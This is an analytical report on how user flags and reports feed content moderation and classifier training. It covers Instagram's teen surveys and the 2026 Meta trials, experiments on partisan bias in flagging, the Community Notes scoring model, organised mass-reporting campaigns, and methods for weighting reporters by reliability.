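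The argument is part of a dispute about end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company from reading messages. Some people had proposed that AI could find abusers from metadata, such as who contacts whom and when. Levy and Robinson reply that moderators couldn't reliably label abuse from metadata, so nearly all the good labels would have to come from reports. A platform that can read messages has other ways to find examples. Unreported abuse is a problem on both kinds of service, though Levy and Robinson's evidence for it is the experience of charities and law enforcement rather than a measured reporting rate.

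Even late reports can help a classifier detect grooming early. If a child reports a conversation after months of grooming, moderators who can read all of it can also label the early messages, and a model could learn the warning signs from them. Levy and Robinson propose running a language model on the child's device that would warn her about a risky conversation and encourage her to report it. Moderators' decisions on those reports would become training labels. The warnings might prompt reports from some victims who would otherwise stay silent, but only where the model had already detected the risk.

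In the BEEF results, people who had received unwanted sexual advances said that they came through direct messages 68.6% of the time. Reports from recipients matter so much for this kind of abuse because direct messages usually have no bystanders to flag them. Strangers were responsible for 93.8% of the advances. Bejar testified that in September 2023, as far as he and the teenagers he knew could tell, Instagram gave minors no way to flag a conversation as containing unwanted sexual advances. If he was right, the platform could not have collected specific labels for the problem even from teenagers who wanted to report it.

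A girl who thinks her groomer is her boyfriend won't describe his advances as unwanted in a survey either. The 13% therefore misses some of the most successful deceptions, though it includes clumsy approaches that she would have recognised and ignored.

### Meta's replies and the trials of 2026

In a March 2025 deposition, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic" and that Meta does not generally share their results, according to Rozen. He also said that most explicit images are sent in private messages, which many people don't want Meta to read. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said that the figure for nude images came from asking users about their experiences, not from reviewing posts, and that the company was proud of its progress.

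Mosseri has a point about surveys, because people forget, misdate events and interpret words such as "bullying" differently, and the error in the first figures for teenagers nearly doubled the rate of unwanted advances. But Meta itself relied on such surveys. Instagram gave BEEF both to ordinary users and to a group from whom it had withheld recent well-being features, and chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point between them. This shows that Meta thought the answers contained useful information, though it need not have trusted the absolute rates, since an error that affects both groups equally cancels out in the comparison. Stone's distinction between experiences and posts is not a reason to dismiss the survey, because reviewing posts could show how many broke the rules but not how many users felt harassed.

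Bejar has since testified before a jury, on 19 August 2026, the first day of a federal trial in California. A coalition of state attorneys general accused Meta of designing its apps to encourage compulsive use by young people and of collecting data from children under 13. The Irish Times' *Ex-Meta staffer testifies daughter, 14, was prey on Instagram* (2026) put the possible penalties at up to €970 million.

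The BEEF slides were an exhibit in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta. In March 2026 a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Instagram and Facebook (MediaPost, *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law*, 2026). In August the judge ruled that Meta was a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million (Moon, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million*, 2026). Of that, $420 million is for treating young people, and the rest is for prevention, screening and other costs over five years (CBS News, *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M*, 2026).

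The jurors found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation. That finding did not require them to decide whether the weekly rate of unwanted advances was 13% or 24.4%, or whether Bejar's 1% was right. New Mexico also won a separate case about Facebook in October 2026, when a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had deceived users about privacy and content moderation (Scripps News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

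## Experiments on whose abuse people flag

Low reporting rates would do less damage if people flagged the same words equally often regardless of the target. Data from real platforms can rarely show whether they do. League of Legends players, for instance, seemed slightly more forgiving of their own team, but teammates and opponents had seen different things. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2026) describes five experiments that kept the wording the same and changed only the target. People flagged abuse of their own side somewhat more often than abuse of the other side. They seldom flagged mere criticism, but when they did, it was usually criticism of their own side.

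An older experiment that Enock and colleagues describe gave some reason to expect this. Americans watched the same video of a protest. Republicans supported police intervention more than Democrats did when viewers believed the protesters were liberals opposing military recruitment, and less when viewers believed they were conservatives opposing an abortion clinic.

### Same words, different target

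The five experiments covered four American disputes: party politics, vaccination, human-made climate change and abortion (two experiments). The researchers filed their planned analyses in advance and collected the data between March and October 2023. After they excluded people who failed attention checks, 1,581 participants remained, about half on each side of each dispute.

Each participant read a short news article followed by mock comments, of which 24 were abusive, 24 were mildly critical and five were neutral. The researchers adapted the abusive comments from a dataset that Burke-Moore, Williams and Bright (2024) had used in *Journalists are most likely to receive abuse* to study 45.5 million tweets aimed at British public figures. Some comments called for hangings, and one described the target group as "truly vermin in human form". A typical critical comment was a complaint that the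 group focused on the wrong issues. Participants clicked a flag icon under any comment they found offensive and would normally want to report.

In the first four experiments, half of the participants saw comments about their own side and half saw comments about the other side. In the fifth, participants saw both kinds mixed in one feed. The table gives the share of each kind of comment that participants flagged.

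| Dispute | Abuse of own side | Abuse of other side | Criticism of own side | Criticism of other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party politics | 50.5% | 43.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Vaccination | 55.3% | 49.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Climate change | 56.5% | 48.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Abortion | 65.4% | 53.7% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Abortion, both targets in one feed | 60.4% | 56.6% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

In the first four experiments, participants flagged 47% to 60% of all the abuse and 1% to 3% of the criticism, so they distinguished the two well. They flagged about half of the abuse aimed at their opponents, and 6 to 12 percentage points more of the abuse aimed at their own side. The gap in percentage points was smaller for criticism, but participants were four to nine times as likely to flag criticism of their own side as criticism of their opponents.

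The researchers judged the flags against their own classification of the comments rather than any platform's policy. A few of the "critical" comments are mild insults, such as the claim that a party's voters "are not very intelligent", so some flags on critical comments may have been reasonable. But that can't explain why people flagged the same comments more when the target was their own side.

According to the abstract, participants were "between 17% and 63% more likely" to flag abuse of their own side, which appears to refer to odds. In the first abortion experiment, the odds of a flag were 65.4 / 34.6 = 1.89 for abuse of one's own side and 53.7 / 46.3 = 1.16 for abuse of the other. The ratio of these odds is 1.63, which matches the 63%. The probability of a flag was only 1.22 times as high (65.4 / 53.7). In terms of probability, people were 7% to 22% more likely to flag abuse of their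 own side across the five experiments.

### Bias on one side only

Republicans flagged 54.9% of the abuse aimed at Republicans and 41.8% of the abuse aimed at Democrats. Democrats showed no such bias, flagging 46.1% of the abuse aimed at their own party and 45.6% of the abuse aimed at the other. In the climate experiment and the first abortion experiment, both sides flagged a larger share of the abuse aimed at their own side.

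The vaccination results are less clear. One of the two statistical analyses found no difference in bias between the camps. The researchers give more weight to the other, which found that opponents of vaccination favoured their own side when flagging abuse, while supporters did so when flagging criticism. Each of these comparisons involves only about 80 people per group, and the experiments overall show no consistent difference between left and right. Enock and colleagues also can't rule out that a news article or a recent event favoured one camp. The results are therefore good evidence that group loyalty affects flagging, but weak evidence about which groups are most prone to it.

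When both targets appeared in one feed, the gap for abuse shrank from 11.7 points to 3.8. Supporters of abortion rights still flagged abuse of their own side more often than abuse of the other (63.1% against 56.8%), but flagged criticism of the two sides at similar rates. Opponents of abortion flagged abuse of the two sides at similar rates, but flagged 6.9% of the criticism of their own side and 3.4% of the criticism of the other.

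Enock and colleagues suggest that seeing both sides under attack reminds people that both suffer abuse, and that professional moderators may be less biased for the same reason. Participants who saw similar insults aimed at both sides may also have guessed the study's purpose and tried to be consistent. The experiments did not test either explanation, so neither has much support yet.

The overall flagging rates almost certainly don't carry over to real platforms. The researchers paid participants, told them to flag abuse and showed them how, and they still left about half of it unflagged. People in Ofcom's trial on a mock video platform reported far less.

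The bias could be larger in real life, because people who flag without pay may be more partisan than average, and real comments are often more ambiguous than a call for a hanging, so loyalty can influence the reader more. It could also be smaller, because many real feeds contain attacks on both sides. The mock comments were plain text, with no usernames, pictures or likes, and all the participants lived in the United States.

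### A platform where 70% of users are on one side

Suppose 70% of a platform's users belong to side A and 30% to side B, and they flag as people did in the first abortion experiment. If everyone is equally likely to see each comment, the chance that a viewer flags abuse aimed at A is 0.7 × 65.4% + 0.3 × 53.7% = 61.9%. The other rates are calculated the same way.

| Comment | Rate among side A | Rate among side B | Rate among all users |
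|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of A | 65.4% | 53.7% | 61.9% |
| Abuse of B | 53.7% | 65.4% | 57.2% |
| Criticism of A | 5.0% | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Criticism of B | 1.0% | 5.0% | 2.2% |

The majority gets slightly more protection from abuse. The gap could not exceed 11.7 points, even if every user belonged to side A. The gap for criticism is only 1.6 points, but it can matter more because criticism is much more common than abuse. In *DoDo Learning*, Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2023) labelled random samples of tweets addressed to British members of parliament and found that about 12% were abusive and 49% were critical. With the same mix, 10,000 comments about each side would include 1,200 abusive ones and 4,900 critical ones. If each comment had one viewer, the flags would be as follows.

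| | Comments about A | Comments about B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags on abuse | 743 | 687 | 56 |
| Flags on criticism | 186 | 107 | 79 |
| All flags | 929 | 794 | 135 |

More than half of the difference in flags comes from criticism. This is true whenever criticism is more than about 2.9 times as common as abuse, because the gap is 4.7 points for abuse and 1.6 points for criticism. If only 2% of the comments were abusive, 9 of the extra flags on comments about A would be on abuse and 79 would be on criticism. About 60% of all flags on comments about A would then be on criticism, compared with 48% for B.

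A classifier that could always tell abuse from criticism would do little harm with these labels. It would score abuse at 0.57 or 0.62 and criticism at 0.02 or 0.04, so a threshold anywhere in between would treat the two sides alike. The trouble comes with comments whose wording leaves some doubt. By the formula for flagging propensity, a comment about A that has a probability p of being abusive would score

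0.619p + 0.038(1 − p)

and a comment about B would score 0.572p + 0.022(1 − p). If the platform removes everything above 0.30, it will remove comments about A that are at least 45% likely to be abusive, and comments about B that are at least 51% likely. That is a modest difference. But if it sends everything above 0.05 to moderators, the cutoffs are about 2% for A and 5% for B, so people who criticise the majority will have their comments reviewed much more readily.

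How the developer turns flags into labels can also widen the gap. Suppose 20 people see each comment, decide independently whether to flag it, and a single flag is enough for the label "abusive". Nearly all abuse of either side gets the label, but so do 54% of the critical comments about A and 36% of those about B. Real users are far less likely to flag a comment than the people in this example, but a popular post may have thousands of viewers.

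### Balancing the two sides

One correction is to give both sides equal weight. This works in the abortion example, because both sides are about equally biased and the biases cancel out. It doesn't work in party politics, because only Republicans favoured their own side. With equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, the average flagging rate would be 50.3% for abuse of Republicans and 44.0% for abuse of Democrats.

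Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, found a similar limit with a larger set of real judgements. They used 16,221 Americans' answers about whether they would remove comments posted on Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They simulated 20-person moderation teams of varying make-up, with one member's recorded judgement deciding each comment, and then measured how much of the toxicity perceived by each group had disappeared.

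As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users did worse than others until they made up more than about 40% of the team, far above their share of the population. Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group even when the team matched the US population. The simulation leaves out differences in who chooses to flag, because the researchers had a judgement from everyone they included. But it suggests that recruiting a representative group of flaggers would not by itself protect everyone equally.

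### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Another approach is to look for agreement between people who usually disagree. X, formerly Twitter, does this in Community Notes, which it launched in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes adding context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. According to X, a note appears publicly if enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful.

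At first, a note needed helpful ratings from 84% of its raters, so a large or energetic camp could get its notes published without any support from the other. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method that replaced this rule. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and "somewhat helpful" counts as 0.5, according to Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*. The model predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

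r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ·fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is the user's extra leniency. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. If they have the same sign, their product is positive and the predicted rating is higher. The remaining term, iₙ, is the helpfulness that viewpoint and leniency don't explain. X publishes the note if iₙ is at least 0.40 and labels it not helpful if iₙ is −0.08 or lower. Otherwise, the note needs more ratings.

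The model isn't given data on who is on the left or the right. It estimates all the terms together by minimising the sum of its squared prediction errors and a penalty on large values. The penalty is five times as heavy for iₙ as for fₙ, so the model attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible.

Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and one camp's members sit at +1 and the other's at −1. Three notes would then get these scores, apart from small errors that the penalties introduce.

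| Ratings | Share helpful | fₙ | iₙ | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from camp A helpful, one from camp B not helpful | 90% | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |
| Ten from camp A helpful, none from camp B | 100% | 0.67 | 0.13 | No |
| Five from each camp helpful | 100% | 0 | 0.8 | Yes |

All three notes would have passed the 84% rule. The second note's ratings alone can't separate helpfulness from viewpoint, and the heavier penalty on iₙ leads the model to assign most of the support to viewpoint.

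Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested the new method in a survey. Compared with people who saw no note, people who saw a note selected by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet, and people who saw a note selected by the 84% rule were 22% less likely. Republicans rated the notes the new method selected about ten percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Democrats rated them about three points more helpful.

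The main drawback is that agreement is rare and slow. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) cites figures showing that only about 13% of posts with at least one note ever display one, and that the note appears 26 hours after the post on average. Half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. A 26-hour delay would be hard to accept for threats or harassment. Coordinated accounts can also fake agreement, and *Gaming Consensus* (2026) describes a filter X has added as a defence, which is based on population samples.

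### What flags would need

Community Notes scoring can't work on flags as platforms now collect them, because a flag button records only objections. If the model were fitted only to flags, every rating would be 1, and giving all posts the same score would fit the data perfectly. Counting missing flags as 0s wouldn't help, since most people who didn't flag a post never saw it. Wojcik and colleagues avoid this second problem by fitting the model only to ratings that people gave.

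Seeing a post and not flagging it is only weak evidence of approval, so asking people directly would be better. Once a post had drawn a few flags, a platform could ask a random sample of users whether it should come down, with "no" as an option. The platform would then use flags only to choose which posts to review, and would take its labels from the answers.

Suppose the platform asks one person from each side and removes a comment only if both object. If the two decide independently, at the rates in the abortion experiment, they will remove 0.654 × 0.537 = 35% of the abuse and 0.05 × 0.0098 = 0.05% of the criticism. These figures are the same for both targets, however large each camp is. But the rule misses 65% of the abuse, whereas a single reader would miss about 40%, so the platform would probably want larger panels and a less demanding rule.

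The platform would also need to know users' viewpoints. The original Community Notes method required at least ten ratings from each rater, and few people flag that often. On Yahoo Answers, 54% of users had flagged nothing. Other reactions could supply the missing data. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) reports that Meta began using "diverse engagement" to rank comments in 2021, after internal experiments in which favouring comments that appealed to different kinds of users reduced views of bullying and violations of its rules.

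Rewarding users whose answers match the final decision could remove the independent judgement that the method needs, because users may shift their answers toward the majority's. In September 2022, Community Notes began basing the right to write notes partly on users' past agreement with outcomes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that raters in the smaller camp then moved toward the larger one, with their average distance from the centre of the scale falling from 0.52 to 0.41. Twitter changed owners in October 2022, so the rule may not be the only cause.

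Requiring agreement is a particular problem for abuse that only its targets recognise. If Black users see a phrase as an insult and most others don't, the model will treat their objections as a difference in viewpoint, just as it treats praise for a partisan note. A platform might do better to ask members of the targeted group, but it would then have to trust that group's judgement of comments about itself.

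## Organised false reporting against creators and activists

Some users try to get a person who has broken no rule thrown off a platform by recruiting others, or running several accounts, to file complaints. Meta calls this "mass reporting" and says its usual purpose is to silence people. League of Legends players who report a teammate out of revenge do something similar on a smaller scale. The people in Enock and colleagues' experiments favoured their own side, but they weren't trying to get anyone removed.

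### Networks that Meta removed

In December 2021 Meta announced that it had removed a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other public critics of the government. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) says the network relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, and filed hundreds or even thousands of complaints against its targets. Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government* describes one method, in which the operators made fake accounts that resembled a target's, then reported the real account as the fake. The Vietnamese government claimed that the accounts Meta removed belonged to "anti-state" elements.

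A campaign with enough willing members doesn't need fake accounts. Pearson reports in *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists* that Facebook shut down E47 in July 2021. E47 was a Facebook group in Vietnam that urged people to flag posts they disliked. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, Second Quarter 2022* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) mentions another mass reporting network in Indonesia. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, Fourth Quarter 2022* (Nimmo and Gleicher, 2023) describes one in Bolivia, which Meta linked to the government and the ruling party. The Bolivian network also ran its own "news media" brands.

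These announcements are good evidence that people organise false flags against political opponents, because Meta can see who filed each complaint. They reveal little about how well this tactic works, since Gleicher gives no figure for how many of the Vietnamese complaints led to a removal, and Meta chooses which networks to announce. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has no section on mass reporting, which could mean that the practice has declined or only that Meta now writes about other threats.

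A recent case in Albania involved copyright notices, which are legal claims rather than ordinary flags. Since May 2026, protesters have opposed a €1.4 billion luxury development on a protected part of the Albanian coast. In *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania's Flamingo Revolution*, published in August, the campaign group Repro Uncensored said it had confirmed dozens of cases of censorship against accounts connected to the protests. Most seemed to involve coordinated copyright reports, and some accounts received several notices within minutes. The group says that one person who filed reports admitted receiving $1,800 in cryptocurrency to take down multiple accounts. Skai.gr's *H Meta μπλοκάρει λογαριασμούς στο Instagram που αντιδρούν στο τουριστικό project* (2026) reports that users said they had received notices about material they had made or filmed themselves.

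If Repro Uncensored is right, platforms restricted these accounts before establishing whether the claims were valid. It is less clear who paid. Gazeta Shqip's *Akuzohet se u mbylli llogaritë e Instagram-it mbështetësve të protestës, reagon Rama* reports that Prime Minister Edi Rama, accused of being responsible, replied that he had lived with his opponents' blame games throughout his career.

### Creators who suspect flags

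Carolina Are, a researcher at Northumbria University who has lost social media accounts herself, studies false reporting from the targets' perspective. For *The assemblages of flagging and de-platforming against marginalised content creators* (2023), she interviewed 12 creators in the UK, Ireland, Italy, Australia and the United States who believed they had lost their Instagram or TikTok accounts because of malicious flags. They described the emotional and financial damage. *The emotional and financial impact of de-platforming on creators at the margins* (Are and Briggs, 2023) reports a related survey of 123 users whom the two platforms had removed. Creators who post nude content or sell sexual services online were especially vulnerable, because the platforms' rules already restrict much of what they do.

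Young adults in Kenya interviewed for *Navigating technology-facilitated abuse* also described coordinated reports against their accounts after they posted about health or queer life. One woman from Mombasa said anyone who disliked you on TikTok could report you and "tell her friends to do the same".

None of these people could see the flags. Instagram or TikTok tells a creator that her account is gone, and she has to guess why from the timing, hostile comments or what other users say. *Flagging as a silencing tool* (Are, 2025), a survey of users of both platforms, found that users who lose an account can't be sure whether anyone reported them, and that people who flag seldom learn whether it worked. Many of those removed therefore feel attacked by their audience as well as by the platform. The studies also can't show how common organised false reporting is, because they recruited people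 who had lost content or accounts rather than a random sample of creators.

Guesses that flags caused a removal can be wrong. When Instagram took down the account of the No Kings protest movement in October 2026, Common Dreams' *Fears of Big Tech Censorship Grow After Meta Suspends No Kings Instagram* (2026) reported fears that technology companies were censoring progressive movements. Meta apologised and gave a different explanation, quoted in Torff's *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity for No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026): an AI tool had been requesting profiles and posts in rapid bursts, and automated bot protections had mistakenly taken the account offline. Outsiders can't check this explanation either, but it shows that a sudden removal during a political dispute need not involve flags. Constantin's *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (2026) reports that software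 also makes such mistakes when no protest is under way.

A malicious flag can still be accurate. An interview with York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes Are's project as being about "grey area" content, which comes close to breaking the rules. Suppose two dancers post equally revealing videos that a strict moderator would remove, and a hostile group reports only one dancer. The moderator may be right to remove the reported videos, but the resulting data will contain many violations by that dancer and none by the other.

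From January to May 2023, Are ran workshops on possible remedies with 45 users from Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas. Participants discussed fictional cases printed on tarot cards and considered how to protect people who think mass reports are getting them censored. *Co-designing Platform Governance Policies* (Are, Collingham and colleagues, 2024) presents their proposals as recommendations to the platforms. Participants wanted detailed explanations of moderation decisions, finer control over what each user sees, and faster appeals for people who register as members of a vulnerable group. They also demanded compensation when platforms fail to protect users, according to Northumbria University's *New report tackles malicious flagging and de-platforming across social media platforms* (2023).

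The workshops started from the assumption that malicious flagging was a problem, so they add little evidence about how common it is. But creators and researchers would both benefit from a notice of whether a user report or a classifier had prompted the removal. The registration proposal is harder to judge, because some users won't want a company to keep a record that they are gay or transgender.

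### From a false flag to a false label

False flags can mislead a classifier in several ways, most simply when the developer treats flags as labels or the number of flags as a measure of severity. Anyone who can organise a thousand complaints can then control the labels, much as trolls can mislead a chatbot by mislabelling its replies.

Moderators reject some false flags on review, but a hurried moderator will uphold others. Suppose a platform has 10,000 posts about a protest and 10,000 about football. In each group, 100 posts break the rules, and users correctly flag 40 of them. A campaign then flags 1,000 harmless posts about the protest.

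| How the developer labels posts | Protest posts labelled harmful | Football posts labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Every flagged post | 1,040 | 40 |
| Upheld flags, if moderators uphold 20% of the false ones | 240 | 40 |
| Upheld flags, if moderators uphold 5% of the false ones | 90 | 40 |

Protest and football posts are equally harmful, yet even when moderators reject 95% of the false flags, protest posts are more than twice as likely to carry the label. The campaign has raised e0(x), the chance that a harmless post draws a flag, only for protest posts. A classifier trained on these labels will tend to give the protesters' slogans higher scores. If the protesters write in a dialect that few other users share, the classifier may learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of harm, because the training data will contain few harmless examples to correct it.

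Repeated reports of a harmless post make its wrongful removal more likely. If 20 reports each get an independent review with a 5% error rate, and one upheld report is enough to remove the post, the probability of removal is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real reviewers would tend to make the same mistakes about the same post, so the true figure would be lower. A platform can avoid most of this added risk by combining all reports of a post into a single case.

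Mistakenly removing a whole account could do more damage. If a developer labels everything on removed accounts as harmful, one wrong decision about an activist with 3,000 posts would produce 3,000 false labels.

The evidence for this chain gets weaker at each step. Meta's reports document large numbers of false complaints. Facebook's removal of the *EastEnders* kiss shows that moderators sometimes uphold mistaken flags, and the Albanian case suggests that organised copyright claims can succeed, but neither shows how often organised flagging works. Stack Overflow trained a classifier on flags, including those its moderators had declined, and the classifier seems to have learned some of the patterns in them. Gleicher doesn't say whether Meta ever trained a classifier on labels from the Vietnamese complaints. The last step, that a campaign has made a classifier more likely to flag its targets'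 topics or dialect, is an inference from how such models learn.

The category of complaint also affects what a classifier could learn from false reports. Many of the Vietnamese complaints alleged impersonation. If moderators had upheld them, the false labels would have trained a fake-account detector to classify some activists as impostors. They would not have affected a hate speech model unless the developer had combined all removals into one "harmful" class.

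### Scoring the reporters

The main defence is to estimate how reliable each reporter is and give less weight to people whose flags are usually wrong. The simplest estimate is the share of a person's past flags that moderators upheld, but this gives a perfect score to someone with one flag and one success. A common correction starts from a uniform prior, meaning that before seeing any flags the platform considers every reliability from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n flags, of which k were upheld, the average of the updated estimates is

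reliability = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

A reporter with 9 of 10 flags upheld scores 10/12, or 0.83, and one with 1 of 10 upheld scores 2/12, or 0.17. Someone who has never flagged anything scores 1/2.

If the platform simply adds up the scores, ten people who score 0.17 count for as much as two who score 0.83, so a campaign can make up for its members' bad records by recruiting more people.

Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues (2017), in *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals*, present a more careful method called Detective. It learns how accurate users are while choosing which stories experts should check. For each user u it estimates two rates: hᵤ, the chance that she flags a fake story she has seen, and mᵤ, the chance that she flags a true one. If ω is the share of stories that are fake, the odds that a particular story is fake are

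ω/(1 − ω) × Π hᵤ/mᵤ × Π (1 − hᵤ)/(1 − mᵤ)

The first product covers the users who flagged the story, and the second covers those who saw it and didn't.

Suppose 20% of stories are fake, so the odds that a story is fake start at 0.25. A flag from a user who flags 90% of fake stories and 10% of true ones multiplies those odds by 9, which raises the probability that the story is fake to 69%. A flag from a spammer who flags 10% of fake stories and 90% of true ones divides the odds by 9, which lowers the probability to about 3%, so his flag is evidence that the story is true. The absence of a flag is usually much weaker evidence. If the accurate user assesses only a tenth of the stories she sees, her flag still multiplies the odds by 9, but her silence multiplies them by 0.92.

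In each round, Detective randomly draws a plausible value for each user's rates, based on that user's record with stories experts have already checked. It uses these values to calculate the probability that each story is fake, then multiplies that probability by the number of people who have yet to see the story. Experts check the stories with the highest results and block the fake ones. Detective then updates the records of everyone who saw the checked stories.

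The random draws lead Detective to test reporters whose accuracy is unknown. Tschiatschek and colleagues consider a case with two reporters, one known to be right slightly more than half the time and the other either always right or always wrong. An algorithm that uses a single best estimate for each can keep relying on the first forever and never learn that the second is always right. Detective will sometimes draw a high value for the second reporter and act on her flags, which reveals her accuracy.

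The researchers tested Detective on a network of 4,039 Facebook users, with simulated stories and flags. Each round added 25 stories, about a fifth of them fake, and experts could check five stories per round. After 100 rounds, Detective had prevented nearly as many views of fake stories as an imaginary algorithm that knew which stories were fake. It worked even when most users were spammers, whereas a method that treated all users as equally reliable got worse as the share of spammers rose.

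The test conditions favoured the algorithm. Experts could check about as many stories as there were new fakes, which no large platform could manage. In most of the simulations, everyone who saw a story also assessed it. The spammers misjudged 90% of stories, far more than a sensible attacker would, so an algorithm that had identified them could reverse their flags and learn as much from them as from those of good users.

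### Good records and wrong reviews

An attacker could report obvious spam for months and reach a score of 0.89, with 90 of 100 flags upheld. One false flag against an activist would lower that score only to 0.88 if moderators declined it. Some criminals already prepare accounts well in advance. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, and believes somebody was probably storing them to use once they had aged. Meta discusses these accounts under fraud and doesn't connect them with false reporting, but they could be used for either.

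Detective's formula also assumes that users flag independently. If one person ran ten accounts with good records, and each flag multiplied the odds by 9, together they would multiply the odds by about 3.5 billion. A platform could treat accounts that often flag the same posts as one reporter, though it would then also discount reports from friends who honestly object to the same abuse.

A more basic problem is that reliability scores depend on the reviews being right. Suppose hurried moderators uphold 8 of one user's 10 false complaints about a drag performer, and decline 8 of another user's 10 justified complaints about a slur the moderators don't recognise. The false reporter then scores 9/12, or 0.75, and the honest one scores 3/12, or 0.25. With each round of such reviews, the platform will trust the false reporter more and give less weight to the honest reporter's flags, including those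 on other subjects. Detective doesn't solve this, because it treats the experts' answers as true.

Successful appeals could correct reporters' scores, as in the method Yahoo patented. But the people most exposed to false flags may find it hardest to appeal. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025) draws on interviews with users who had lost content or accounts, and found significant barriers, particularly for transgender people and sex workers. If their appeals fail, the false reporters keep their scores and the false labels stay in the data.

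Newcomers have a different problem because they have no record of upheld flags. If a platform acts quickly only on reports from users who score above 0.7, a new user needs two upheld flags in a row to qualify, so a woman whose first flag is against a stalker would not get a quick response. Many people will never build a record. Most Yahoo Answers users, for example, never flagged anything. Even frequent reporters may not be reliably accurate. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite a study of LinkedIn in which only a few users were consistently good at spotting fake accounts.

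The EU's trusted flaggers are organisations that national regulators accredit to report illegal content, so they don't need to build up a score. Regulators can suspend them for inaccurate reports. But in *There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026), one organisation says its application took more than 200 hours of work, a workload that rules out most individual victims.

Platforms can limit the harm to newcomers and minorities by using reliability scores only to decide which flags moderators read first. They could also send a random sample of flags from low-scoring reporters to a second reviewer who knows the relevant dialect or community. If that reviewer often overturned the first decision, the platform would know the scores were wrong and could correct the labels before training on them.

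## Meta and EU law since 2025: enforcement that depends on reports

Gaps and errors in users' reports do more damage when a platform waits for a report before it acts. In January 2025, Meta said it would rely more on someone reporting content before it acted on less severe violations, such as bullying and harassment. Its automated systems would focus on illegal and "high-severity" violations, and the company's examples were terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams (Fortune, 2025). Meta also loosened its hate speech rules and began replacing its US fact-checkers with Community Notes.

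Bejar told Fortune that he was more worried about the changes to how Meta handled harmful content than about the changes to fact-checking, which got most of the attention. His comparison with Instagram's 2021 survey had suggested that only 1% of people who have a bad experience report it. At that rate, a post that upsets 200 people will probably draw at least one report, but a comment that upsets only its target almost never will. Waiting for reports therefore works much better for abuse with a large audience, though many people may see it before anyone reports it.

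Meta said it made the change because it had been removing too much. In its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, when it was removing millions of items a day. It switched off some error-prone automated systems while it worked on them, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. For teenagers, it continued to hide bullying without waiting for a report.

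### Removals, prevalence and precision

Removals fell sharply at first. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that Meta acted on 3.4 million hateful posts on Facebook in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest figure since 2018. Spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter. Meta probably acted on fewer hateful posts partly because its looser rules allowed some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people that it would previously have removed.

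Meta also publishes a proactive rate, the share of the content it acted on that it found before any user reported it. This rate fell across a range of policy areas in the first quarter of 2025. Social Media Today reported a 20% drop for bullying and harassment over three quarters, but did not specify whether it meant per cent or percentage points. The rate remained high for at least one type of violation that Meta still looked for itself. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them.

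The proactive rate can make a cutback in automated detection look smaller than it is. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 bullying posts, 900 found by its software and 100 reported by users, for a proactive rate of 90%. If the software then finds only 450 and user reports still lead to 100 removals, the rate falls to 82%, but total removals fall by 45%.

Meta puts more weight on prevalence, its estimate of the share of views that go to violating content, and says prevalence has stayed consistent in most areas. In the first quarter after the change, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose only from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose much more.

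| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistaken removals |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

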